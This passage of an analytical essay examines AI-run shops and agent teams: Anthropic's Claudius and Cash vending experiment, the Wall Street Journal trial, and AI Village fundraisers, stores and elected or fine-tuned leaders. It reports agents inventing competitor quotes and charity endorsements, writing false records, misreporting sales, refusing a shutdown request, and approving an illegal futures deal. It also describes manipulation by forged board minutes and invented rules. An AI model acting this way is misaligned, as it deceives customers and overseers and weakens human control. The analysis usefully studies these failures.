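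Opus 5 did well, but it also cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Anthropic's real shop had refunded too much. A model that refunded the shop's office customers so little might earn more for a few months but lose their trust.

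A change of model can therefore multiply a simulated shop's profit or shrink it, even when the scaffold stays the same. That makes the upgrades a serious candidate for explaining the real shop's recovery. But the original simulation models customers with a formula, so it leaves out what hurt Claudius most, which was customers pleading for discounts. Anthropic's account of phase two fits this. Claudius got much better at finding goods, setting reasonable prices and completing sales with honest customers, which is the kind of work Vending-Bench measures, but it stayed just as eager to please through both upgrades.

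### The evidence for each change

| Change | Evidence that it helped | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 to 4, then 4.5 | Large gaps between models in *Vending-Bench*; steady profits soon after the release of Sonnet 4.5 | Tools and prompts changed in the same months; no meaningful profit by late August with Sonnet 4 |
| Customer records | Anthropic marks the date on its chart but gives no separate effect | Newer models, other new tools |
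| Purchase cost always in view | Anthropic reports better pricing overall | The rule about checking prices has the same aim |
| Web browser | Anthropic says the research tools "helped a lot" | Claudius may have used it mostly because of the rule |
| Payment before ordering | No figure | May also have led to more refunds |
| Checking price and delivery time before quoting | Anthropic ranks it among the most effective changes; prices and waits rose | A newer model may check more often without the rule |
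| Clothius | Decent profits on many products, and a margin above 40 percent on stress balls | New products and design tools, and little competition for branded goods |
| Laser etching machine | Some tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit | Clothius was already selling some at a profit; unclear who paid for the machine |
| New locations | More machines and customers | The profit chart combines all locations |
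| Better prompts | Anthropic says they reduced unwise discounts | The CEO's approval rule, tired staff |
| Staff tired of asking for deals | Anthropic saw fewer attempts | Some staff moved on to other tricks |

Most of the evidence in the table is Anthropic's own judgment, which deserves some weight because its staff watched the shop every day. Among the scaffold changes, the procedure has the strongest support, because Anthropic observed the intermediate effects it should have had, higher prices and longer waits. The model upgrades have the best evidence from outside the shop.

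Several of the changes probably depended on each other. The browser supplied the prices, the rule required Claudius to look them up, and a newer model was more likely to obey the rule. Adding up their separate effects could therefore give the wrong total. Testing every combination of the 11 changes in the table would take 2,048 different set-ups, which is impossible in an office and expensive even in a simulation. Removing one change at a time and measuring how much worse the shop did would take only a few dozen simulated runs. *AutoVend* notes that some newer simulations also try to attribute each gain or loss to particular actions. Anthropic could have done something similar with its sales records, by sorting the weekly losses into bad quotes, discounts, refunds and unsold stock before and after each change.

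### The shop in 2026

Little new information about the shop's finances has come out since December 2025. Anthropic had published three reports on Claude in commerce by late April 2026, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), but the third was about a marketplace. Two February 2026 articles, one by Lewis-Kraus and the other Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*, mostly retell the first phase, so their stories of losses and fake discount codes date from spring 2025.

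Petersson gave the most positive account at a Fortune conference in June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that six months after it opened, the shop was doing so well "that it started to become a bit boring". After a year, he said, he didn't think humans could do much better. The six-month mark would be September 2025, just before the steady profits on Anthropic's chart. Petersson gave no figures, and he runs the company that supplies the agents, but his account agrees with what Backlund said that month about Claudius's better pricing.

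Petersson attributed the success to the simplicity of the business. He told the audience that AIs do better with simpler operations and that vending machines were still among the best fits. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had just struggled when about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for the conference and dozens of requests arrived at once. Vendo lost track of several orders and wrote notes saying that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It rushed to order everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time. Record-keeping tools couldn't prevent this, because the agent itself had written the false records. Petersson said that the agent was really good with "a singular task" but got overwhelmed by a hundred at the same time, which is also a reason to have different agents handle T-shirts and snacks.

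## Did a second agent make the shop harder to cheat?

The 2025 changes helped Claudius most with honest customers, but many of its customers were trying to trick it. In phase one, Lewis-Kraus reports, employees made up discount codes, and one got 100 percent off. Anthropic added Cash partly to stop such losses. Four episodes from phase two, three among Anthropic's staff and the fourth in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, give some idea of how much protection Cash provided.

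### An onion contract that both agents liked

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash usually heard from customers through Claudius, but this time it wrote to the engineer itself and called the idea "Brilliant!" It had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and it proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference in price.

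If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe the engineer $60 (400 pounds at $0.15). If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop would be betting on the price of onions without selling any. If $0.65 was a fair guess at the January price, it would earn nothing on average, although Cash's own rule required a margin of at least 50 percent.

According to Anthropic, both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts like this. Cash then canceled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach."

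Cash, the supervising agent, made things worse in this case by approving the deal and writing its terms. The shop's other safeguards would probably have missed the problem too. Cash had researched the price, a step Anthropic's procedure for quotes required of Claudius, but that procedure didn't include asking whether a deal was legal or what the shop would gain from it. A human still had to make the shop's purchases, but this contract didn't involve a purchase.

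Cash also seems to have taken the staff member's word about the law. The law is real, so this worked out well, but a customer can just as easily invent a rule, as one of the Journal's reporters later did.

### A disputed vote and an offer of illegal wages

Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the CEO agent, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg." A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. When the colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir," Claudius apparently confused choosing a name with choosing a boss and announced that Mihir had been elected CEO. The people running the project had to take back control and give the job to Cash, the agent they had already planned to appoint.

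Cash seems not to have started work by then, so it could not object. But the episode shows that the CEO's position was weak from the start, because Claudius was willing to accept a new boss on one customer's report of a vote. Counting one vote per Slack account would have prevented this without a second agent.

Nobody had to trick Claudius in the shoplifting episode. A member of Anthropic's education team reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which Anthropic notes is well below California's minimum wage. The job also made little business sense, because at the $3.00 Claudius charged for a Coke Zero in phase one, a guard would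 have to prevent more than three thefts an hour to cover the wage.

Claudius needed Cash's approval to offer a wage because it was a financial decision, but it mentioned this only after another colleague had objected. Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius ever asked Cash. The colleague's objection had already stopped the offer, and the hierarchy gave Claudius a polite way to withdraw it.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

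By the autumn, Anthropic's employees were attacking the shop less often, so the company looked for new testers. In mid-November 2025 it lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal for about three weeks so that reporters could try both the phase-one version and the newer one with a CEO agent. Joanna Stern, who ran the trial, describes it in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch-screen kiosk. It had no sensors or door locks, so the shop relied on customers' honesty and a security camera that Stern attached to the top. She also received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the inventory. Claudius started with $1,000 and had instructions to make a profit.

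In the first version, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 with no supervising agent, and Stern had to approve each purchase. While only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, Claudius followed the rules strictly. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", turned down a request for cigarettes and raised concerns about selling underwear.

Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on a Monday when everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius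 set every price to zero.

Around the same time, it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and then gave them all away. The Journal says Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red, but its headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may explain the lower figure, but the article doesn't reconcile the two. It is also unclear whether the $1,000 is measured from zero or from the starting balance. *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, interprets the figure to mean that the losses exceeded the initial budget.

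Stern's approval should have been a strong check on purchases, but the PlayStation arrived anyway, so she presumably approved it. She was running a test and had good reason to see what would happen. An owner risking their own money would probably have lost less.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash. Stern could read the private chat between the agents, where Cash reported that it had stopped the free promotion and would monitor revenue. For a while, Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests.

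Long returned with forged documents. One was a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Another was the minutes of a board meeting, which named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and all for-profit vending.

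At first, Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt aimed at the CEO's authority. Cash replied that its authority stood until somebody proved otherwise. It told Claudius to require Long to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record, and to denounce the minutes publicly if she couldn't. But after talking it over further with Claudius, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

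The Journal doesn't print the end of that conversation. It reports only that Cash "went into a tailspin", so it isn't clear which agent gave in first or whether any of the four people vouched for the meeting. The copy of the article in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, omits the agents' messages, which makes it seem that they believed the forgery immediately.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
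| Model | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervising agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | Stern approved each one | Claudius could place single orders of up to $80 on its own |
| Trick that made everything free | An invented company rule | Forged company documents and board minutes |
| Loss | More than $1,000 in the red | No separate figure |

The shop ended up giving everything away in both versions. Long used better props in the second, which may mean that the shop had become harder to cheat, or she may just have enjoyed making them. The strict period is also weak evidence that Cash made a difference, because Claudius had been strict at the start of the first version too, and the newer model might have stayed strict for a while without a boss. Stern doesn't say how long the strict period lasted, but the whole second version ran for two weeks at most.

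The second version also loosened one control by letting Claudius place small orders without Stern's approval. The $80 limit would have stopped it from buying a PlayStation on its own, but 13 orders at the limit would have used up the original $1,000.

### How a customer could reach the CEO

In the newsroom, Cash couldn't look in the fridge or walk over to Long's desk. Claudius told it about her documents and gave its own opinion of her claims. That opinion was correct at first, and a human manager might have stopped the matter after such a warning. But Cash kept discussing it with Claudius and gave in, as it often had over discounts in Anthropic's shop. Anyone who could persuade Claudius therefore had a good chance of persuading Cash. The onion contract went wrong in a different way. Cash heard from the engineer directly and still made the same mistake as Claudius, which ran on the same model.

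Cash's plan for checking the minutes was weak because the names of the four people it proposed to ask probably came from the forged minutes, since it wanted confirmation from an "actual board member." If so, Cash questioned whether the meeting had taken place but not whether the board existed. It would also have accepted confirmation from any one of the four. All of them seem to have been in the Slack channel with everyone else who could get free snacks, and Rob was presumably Rob Barry, who had already talked Claudius into dropping its prices. Andon Labs, which set up the shop, could have told Cash that there was no board, but Cash didn't propose asking it.

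Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius might have gone wrong because its context window had filled up. A model can more easily lose track of its goals as instructions, conversations and history accumulate. In principle, a supervising agent should help, because it has its own context window and can keep track of the goal. But a long discussion with Claudius would fill that window with the same argument, and the supervisor would lose this advantage.

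The CEO's authority also had a weak basis. In Anthropic's shop it rested on a message from Cash, and in the newsroom Long removed it by sending minutes. Barry's rule about identities and the colleague's claim about the vote for "Big Dawg" worked the same way. Claudius had no reliable way to tell real instructions from invented ones, so anyone who could write to it could claim authority over it.

Andon Labs had a version of this problem by August 2025. Its Slack link gave agents only users' names, so customers created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and got an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a human still had to make the final purchase. Showing the agent a unique account number would have exposed the impostor, but it wouldn't have stopped Long, who posted the forged minutes under her own name. Another Andon Labs agent created its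 own board of directors without any forgery and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

Stricter enforcement of the CEO's approval wouldn't have saved the Journal's shop, because the CEO gave its approval. A checkout that refused any price below cost, with only Andon Labs able to lift the restriction, would have worked better. The coup would still have fooled the agents, but they couldn't have sold anything below cost. The drawback is that they would also have needed a human's permission for real clearance sales.

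### Do deliberate attacks count?

Anthropic reasonably replies that these customers were attacking the shop on purpose, and that it wanted them to. It says its staff had fun helping to find flaws, and it invited the Journal to do the same. Logan Graham called the reporters the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen (red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and said that older models would have done far worse. Andon Labs typically saw several attempts a day to trick its agents at every site, and it admits that this makes its tests less realistic.

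For phase two, Anthropic also didn't add any new guardrails or classifiers (programs that screen messages for attempts to manipulate a model). Graham told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the public Claude models. Meanwhile, ordinary business improved, and Anthropic's chart shows that the shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss.

Hardly anyone would write 140 messages for a free bag of chips, so this reply is convincing about how often such losses would occur, but less so about how much they would cost. A small shop can lose months of profit in a day. Suppose a shop makes $50 a week. A single loss of $1,000 would wipe out 20 weeks of profit. Not every trick took hours, either, since Barry needed only a made-up rule, and a customer with more to gain than snacks would probably try harder than he did.

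The lack of new defenses doesn't fully excuse Cash either. Forged minutes are an unusual test of a shop manager, but they were meant to make everything free, and Cash's job included preventing giveaways.

By June 2026, at least one of Andon Labs' agents was harder to fool. Lichtenberg reports that when Fortune's staff tried to break Vendo before their conference, one of them used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether Vendo had a supervising agent, so a newer model could fully explain the improvement. Petersson was relieved that illegal goods weren't easy to get from AIs, which suggests that the letter asked for something prohibited. If so, it was an easier test than Long's, since Claudius had turned down harmful items even in phase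 one.

Vendo also refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to shut down and hand control back to a human. That was sensible if the person had no authority to ask. But an agent that rejects every claim of authority made in a chat will also reject a true one, so the people in charge need another way to reach it.

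## Did teams and leaders help in the AI Village?

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, which may partly explain why neither reliably caught the other's mistakes. The AI Village puts agents from rival companies into one chat, so its teams are more varied. It isn't a business, but its agents have raised money for charity, run online stores and worked under leaders, including one they trained themselves.

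### How the Village works

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, opened the Village in April 2025 with four agents, two built on Anthropic's models and two on OpenAI's, which worked for two hours each weekday. Models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek joined later. By the end of December, the Village had pursued 16 goals with 19 models, according to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* by the organizer Tekofsky. By June 2026, more than 15 agents were working four hours a day, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*.

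Each agent has its own computer, internet access, and accounts with Google and the code-hosting site GitHub. It sees a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click or a chat message. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember. The agent then starts again with its instructions, its notes and recent events in the Village, and can recover anything else only by searching the Village's history. The notes can leave out important things. Binksmith says that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

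The organizers usually set a new goal each Monday and send perhaps one to four more messages during the week. The agents work as a flat team unless the goal calls for a leader. They used to share one group chat, but there are now so many agents that they use two. The strongest model from each major company is in #best, and the others are in #rest.

The agents have no special tools for running a shop or a fundraiser. To see whether the scaffold was limiting them, the organizers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They noticed no major difference over four months. Binksmith still expects tools built for a particular job to improve results on it.

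### Two fundraisers and four stores

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. In a little over five weeks the agents raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. They divided up the social networks. OpenAI's o1 took Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot. Its successor, o3, made images for the campaign and then had trouble sharing the files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first donation page, ran the Twitter account and sent out a press release, and Tekofsky credits it with most of the money. The agents also duplicated each other's work on tracking donations, and they spent so much time on planning documents that the organizers had to urge them to do something else.

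In April 2026 the organizers gave newer models the same goal and a similar number of hours. These agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) counts 17 donors and 29 campaign pages. AI wrote that summary and most others on the Village's timeline, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

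The $510 doesn't include the cost of running the agents. Binksmith puts the Village's computing and infrastructure costs at around $10,000 a month as of June 2026, while *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives about $50,000 a year. At those rates, the Village spent roughly $3,000 to $8,000 during the three-week drive, or 6 to 15 times what it raised. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of the fundraising, because some of the agents spent those weeks on a role-playing game. The organizers also run the Village to learn about agents and don't expect it to pay for itself.

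The closest the Village has come to an AI-run business was a contest in the summer of 2025, in which four agents each opened a merchandise store. They sold through Printful, a company that prints T-shirts and other goods to order, so they didn't have to pay for stock in advance. At the end an organizer checked their Printful accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025):

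| Agent | Orders | Sales | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

Opus made less on each order than Sonnet did, but it won because it had three times as many orders. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Opus wrote more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without registering, and some of them advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5 percent. o3, a rival with a reason to doubt Opus, tried the checkout itself and published an article saying that the discount didn't exist. Cash, by contrast, mostly heard about the office shop's customers from Claudius.

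The agents kept poor track of their own sales. o3 counted no orders when it had eight, and Opus counted far more than its 24. Other Village pages give different totals for the contest, and some seem to repeat the agents' miscounts.

### Helpers, fans and pranksters

Newer models raised a quarter as much money in 2026 as older models had in 2025, but Tekofsky (2026) doesn't see this as a step backward. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, she explains that most of the 2025 donations came from people who were following the agents' progress, and that fewer people were excited to watch in 2026. In the first drive, viewers could also write in the group chat, where they prodded the agents and helped them when they got stuck. By 2026 only agents could use the chat. An AI-run fundraiser was also no longer much of a novelty, since many people were by then using agents at work.

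The 2026 agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had just spent a week on social networks for agents and kept posting there, though few of the readers had any money to give. One of these networks was a small blogging site with 37 writers, where Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes another distraction. The agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AIs, so they built procedures for proving that their donation links were genuine. They put more effort into this than into reaching donors. Reaching donors had become harder, though, because the organizers now had to approve any message to a stranger, a rule they introduced after earlier agents overestimated how much people would value hearing from them.

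The models, the chat, the audience and the rules on outreach all changed between the two drives. The fall from $1,984 to $510 is therefore very little evidence of whether the newer models are better or worse at fundraising, or whether a team suits the job.

Human viewers also affected the merchandise contest, especially in its first days. Some solved CAPTCHAs for the agents. Opus spent over an hour on a "Create store" button that wouldn't work, until a viewer told it the store's name was too long. Other viewers played pranks, announcing a boom in squirrel merchandise and government subsidies for Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and made a bear T-shirt. Partway through, the organizers closed the chat to humans to see what the agents would do without advice.

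The organizers had to step in to help Gemini near the end. It had blamed software bugs for two weeks of trouble and had published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had mostly been clicking in the wrong places, according to the organizers' notes on *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini's article for AI Digest.

Many customers were viewers of the Village, and they were unusually forgiving. Several shirts came in only one size because the agents hadn't understood Printful's form. One viewer bought a shirt that was too small to wear because it came only in extra-small. Ordinary shoppers would probably have gone elsewhere, so the $255 the four stores made in total may overstate what the same agents could earn from strangers.

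After the contest, Gemini complained that a "Continue" button was broken. According to the AI-written summary, a viewer worked out that the form was rejecting Gemini's shirt prices because they were below what Printful charged for the shirts. The form blocked below-cost prices, which Cash often failed to do in Anthropic's shop, and Gemini could not have overridden that limit by pleading.

### How the agents affected each other's work

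In May 2025 the organizers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. During the planning, o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and soon every agent believed it was real. Tekofsky says the mistake used up more than eight hours of each agent's time, about a sixth of the hours the Village ran on that goal. The event still took place, and 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco.

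The agents in the chat came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so using models from different companies didn't protect them. Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with whatever someone else has said. It might have helped to require a second agent to open a document before anyone planned around it. But agents may keep believing in a document even after they fail to find it. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document that one of them had invented. When humans told them that it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting, because their logs showed that they had searched for it.

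Errors can also grow when agents write them down and reuse them. In October 2025, while trying to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web page that checks which benefits a person might qualify for and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated it as an endorsement and made a note to mention it in later emails. By the end they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the page to check more than 100 million possible beneficiaries. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this project and another on a puzzle game, most of which contained made-up claims about charities or about how many people played the game. Only dozens got through, because the agents had invented many of the addresses.

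Sharing information had better results in August 2025, when the agents competed to complete as many online games as possible in a week. They announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the agents that switched scored more than they would have done alone. When the organizers reran the contest without letting the agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it found. This is the closest the Village has come to reporting an ablation, although Tekofsky gives no scores. She says the copying backfired on the contest, presumably because it hid which agent was best at choosing games. A business owner would welcome the copying, because if one agent finds a product that sells, the owner wants the others to stock it too.

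Tekofsky's review of 2025 has only one sentence on the most important comparison, between a single agent and the whole Village. The organizers ran "a few experiments" in which one agent pursued a Village goal by itself, and these agents were typically "similarly effective to the whole village". She doesn't say which goals they used or how they judged the results. If she is right, most of the extra agents added cost without improving the outcome much. The first fundraiser fits this, since one of the four agents did most of the work.

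The result could also mean that something other than the agents limited the outcome. If only 60 viewers were willing to give $30 each to an AI's fundraiser, one agent with a working donation page would raise $1,800, and so would ten agents. In tasks with more room to improve, a team might do better or worse than a single agent, and controlled tests have found both.

The Village may also have become better at catching errors. In the summer of 2025 the agents mostly agreed with o3, which the organizers eventually removed after it had given false information for months. In July 2026 the organizers gave each agent a separate long-term goal. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 kept making up figures, that its peers corrected it, and that every new agent picked up the habit of checking work by running it again. This is another AI-written summary, so it needs the same caution.

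### An elected leader

The Village had little experience of hierarchy before 2026, apart from a rotating leadership that the agents set up during a break in June 2025. On 5 January 2026 the organizers told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a long day.

Several agents proposed voting systems at once. GPT-5 drew up a timetable and a ballot in Google Forms, but nobody published the form. Fifty minutes after the deadline, the agents switched to approval voting in the chat, where each voter can back any number of candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. The Village had about 11 agents at the time, so at least five must have approved all three candidates, and the vote gave little indication of who would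 lead well. DeepSeek then won a runoff by seven votes to one, with none for the third candidate.

DeepSeek chose an interactive fiction game, in which the player makes choices that change the story. The agents built a version that day and spent the next three days repairing it. The first fix restored a missing scene but created links that led nowhere. The second repaired the links but broke the endings. The third repaired the endings but left the developers' working files in the package, and the fourth produced a clean copy. More than once, agents reported no broken links, and the next agent to check found serious faults. The checks eventually worked because agents kept testing work that others had already approved.

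That Friday the agents voted again, and DeepSeek beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine votes to none, with Gemini voting for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's new project was a knowledge base about the Village's recent history, and the team merged 40 entries into an archive on DeepSeek's computer. The agents can't reach each other's machines directly, so DeepSeek had to send the archive to the others. It can't process images, so it works only through typed commands, and it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive. It tried to post the archive in the chat as 12 blocks of text, but the chat cut off the first one. At the end of the day, the archive was still on DeepSeek's computer.

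It is hard to see what DeepSeek added as leader. It chose the projects, which the organizers normally do in one message, and declared the game finished, while Claude Opus 4.5 led much of the repair work. The agents spent nearly an hour and a half of a four-hour day on the election before casting a vote that counted. An experienced manager might have asked on the first day how the team would test and deliver the game, but the summary doesn't mention DeepSeek doing so.

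### A leader that its followers trained

In late May 2026 the organizers asked the agents in #best to create their own leader by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behavior. The new agent would take charge of the room and decide what to work on and how. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* is the organizers' account.

GPT-5.5 wanted the leader to be a manager who mainly handed out tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model, Qwen3-8B, because it would be quick to work with, and wrote 10 sample situations with the right response to each. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger model. Opus ignored this, assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus's plan, and told Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached a consensus, which Kimi accepted.

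With 25 more examples from the Village's history, the agents had 35 to train on, far fewer than the usual hundreds or thousands. After about ten attempts, they got a small model running in the Village as leader. It eventually sent a chat message but couldn't use any of its other tools. On the third day, the organizers told the agents to start from the most capable model they could use, which was Kimi K2.6.

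The agents now prompted Kimi to behave like the leader they wanted and used its answers as training data, which gave them 22 different examples. They also found a problem unrelated to training. According to AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), their test left out the model's current goal, so the model filled the gap with placeholders. Adding one line with the goal raised one version's score from 0.793 to 0.927. As with Claudius's inventory system, the model did better once the scaffold gave it a fact it needed.

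The agents in #best, which Claude Opus 4.8 had joined by then, voted unanimously to keep the new leader. The leader immediately got stuck because it had opened the Village's website, which shows each agent's screen live, and was watching its own screen. It started assigning work once it closed that page.

The organizers doubt that 22 examples could have taught the model any new ability. They say it learned at most a style, which the agents described as concise, calm and consensus-building. Putting the examples in the model's instructions might have worked just as well, although training makes each step cheaper to run. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of giving an ordinary Kimi the title of leader and a certain way of talking.

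### Five days on a dashboard

From 1 to 5 June the leader had a team of four: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. It decided to build Village Pulse, a web page of statistics about the Village, such as how many messages each agent sends and who talks to whom. AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) reports that the leader assigned each agent a part of the program and had a working version within about 40 minutes.

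That would have been a good moment to ask whether the Village needed anything more from the page, but the team worked on it for the full 20 hours of the week and made more than 50 additions, including charts, exports and a display of the busiest weekday. On the last day the leader ordered seven rounds of quality checks, often in capital letters, writing "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by." When the leader ran out of credits that afternoon, its team members reviewed each other's code until it came back.

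By the end, the program passed 392 automated tests that exercised every line of its code. The organizers say the page works and looks roughly right. But the code didn't filter out humans, so an organizer called Adam appeared among the AI models as a very competitive one. The tests missed this because they checked only that the code ran as its writers intended, and the writers hadn't accounted for humans in the data.

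This hierarchy did well in some ways, since the agents followed instructions, finished something and didn't argue. Anthropic's shop had more trouble getting Claudius to wait for Cash, partly because both could buy the same things, whereas here the leader gave each agent its own part of the program. But the week could only be as useful as the project the leader chose, which was a dashboard about the Village for the Village. No customer or donor was waiting for it, so there is no profit or other outside measure to judge it by.

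### Why nobody voted the leader out

The agents could have replaced their leader at any time if every agent except the leader had voted for removal. They would then have gone back to fine-tuning a new one. Nobody called a vote, and Gemini and others were still praising the leader at the end.

The organizers think the pace was partly responsible. The leader kept the agents so busy that they never stopped to consider whether their work was any good. It was partly following instructions, because at the start of the week the organizers had told it to keep its team taking actions and had warned everybody not to switch to monitoring or waiting. The leader took this too far when it ordered "NO pausing."

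The organizers also point to the agents' habit of seeking consensus. The voting rule made this worse, because a single satisfied agent could block the leader's removal. One of the four voters was Kimi K2.6, the model the leader was built on, which had also supplied the examples of how the leader should talk. Removing the leader would also have required more fine-tuning, with no assurance of a better result.

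The agents may have had no strong reason to complain, since they had asked for a manager who would hand out tasks and they got one. When the organizers asked separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini what makes a good leader, both argued against micromanagement. But what a model says about leadership in general may have little influence on what it does during a project.

Village agents have voted each other out under other conditions. Kozobarich describes a role-playing game in which some agents were secret saboteurs who had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. DeepSeek decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also expelled another agent after a technical failure, and let the decision stand when an organizer explained the next day that the failure had been real. These agents had instructions to look for traitors,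 while the leader's team was told to follow its leader. In both cases, the agents seem to have responded more to the set-up than to the quality of the evidence.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that workers will keep a bad AI manager in check. An owner who wants that check should have someone outside the team review the leader's choices at fixed times, such as after the first working version of a product. In June, that reviewer would have had a decision to make within the first hour.

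### One run per goal

Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The organizers run each goal once, with one copy of each model, so the Village shows that a false belief can spread through a team of different models, but not how often this happens or whether a leader would have stopped it. Each copy also carries its own memories. During the merchandise contest, Gemini filled its notes with reports of bugs, and so came to expect that its next misclick would be a bug too. A fresh copy might have sold more shirts.

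Neither leadership experiment isolates the effect of having a leader. In the June week, the older models in #rest had no leader and apparently carried on with projects of their own. Claude Opus 4.5 brought its collection of short philosophical fragments to about 850,000, adding 200,000 in a single day. A manager might well have redirected that effort. But #rest also had different models and different instructions, so the difference between its output and the led group's dashboard can't be attributed to leadership alone.

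The organizers could fairly easily run a better test. They could put the same models in both rooms with the same goal, appoint a leader in only one room, and move the leader role to the other room the following week. Even four or five repetitions would be informative if the goal had an outside measure of success, such as donations from people who had never heard of the Village. Binksmith has also released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could count how often agents correct each other with and without a leader.

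### Elected leaders in a simulated fishery

Simulations can provide the repeated trials that the Village lacks. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from electing a leader, based on 640 games in which agents share a lake full of fish.

The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. In each of up to six rounds, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below a minimum, for example 5 units, the game ends. Each agent gains by catching more, but if they all do, the stock collapses and no one can keep fishing.

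Each agent can take at most (Sρ − M) / (kρ) if the lake is to refill completely, where S is the current stock, M is the most the lake can hold, ρ is the growth factor and k is the number of agents. With eight agents, a full lake and the average growth factor of 2, the limit is (200 − 100) / 16, or 6.25 units each. If everybody takes 6.25, they catch 50, the other 50 double, and the lake is full again. If everybody takes 12, they catch 96 and the game ends.

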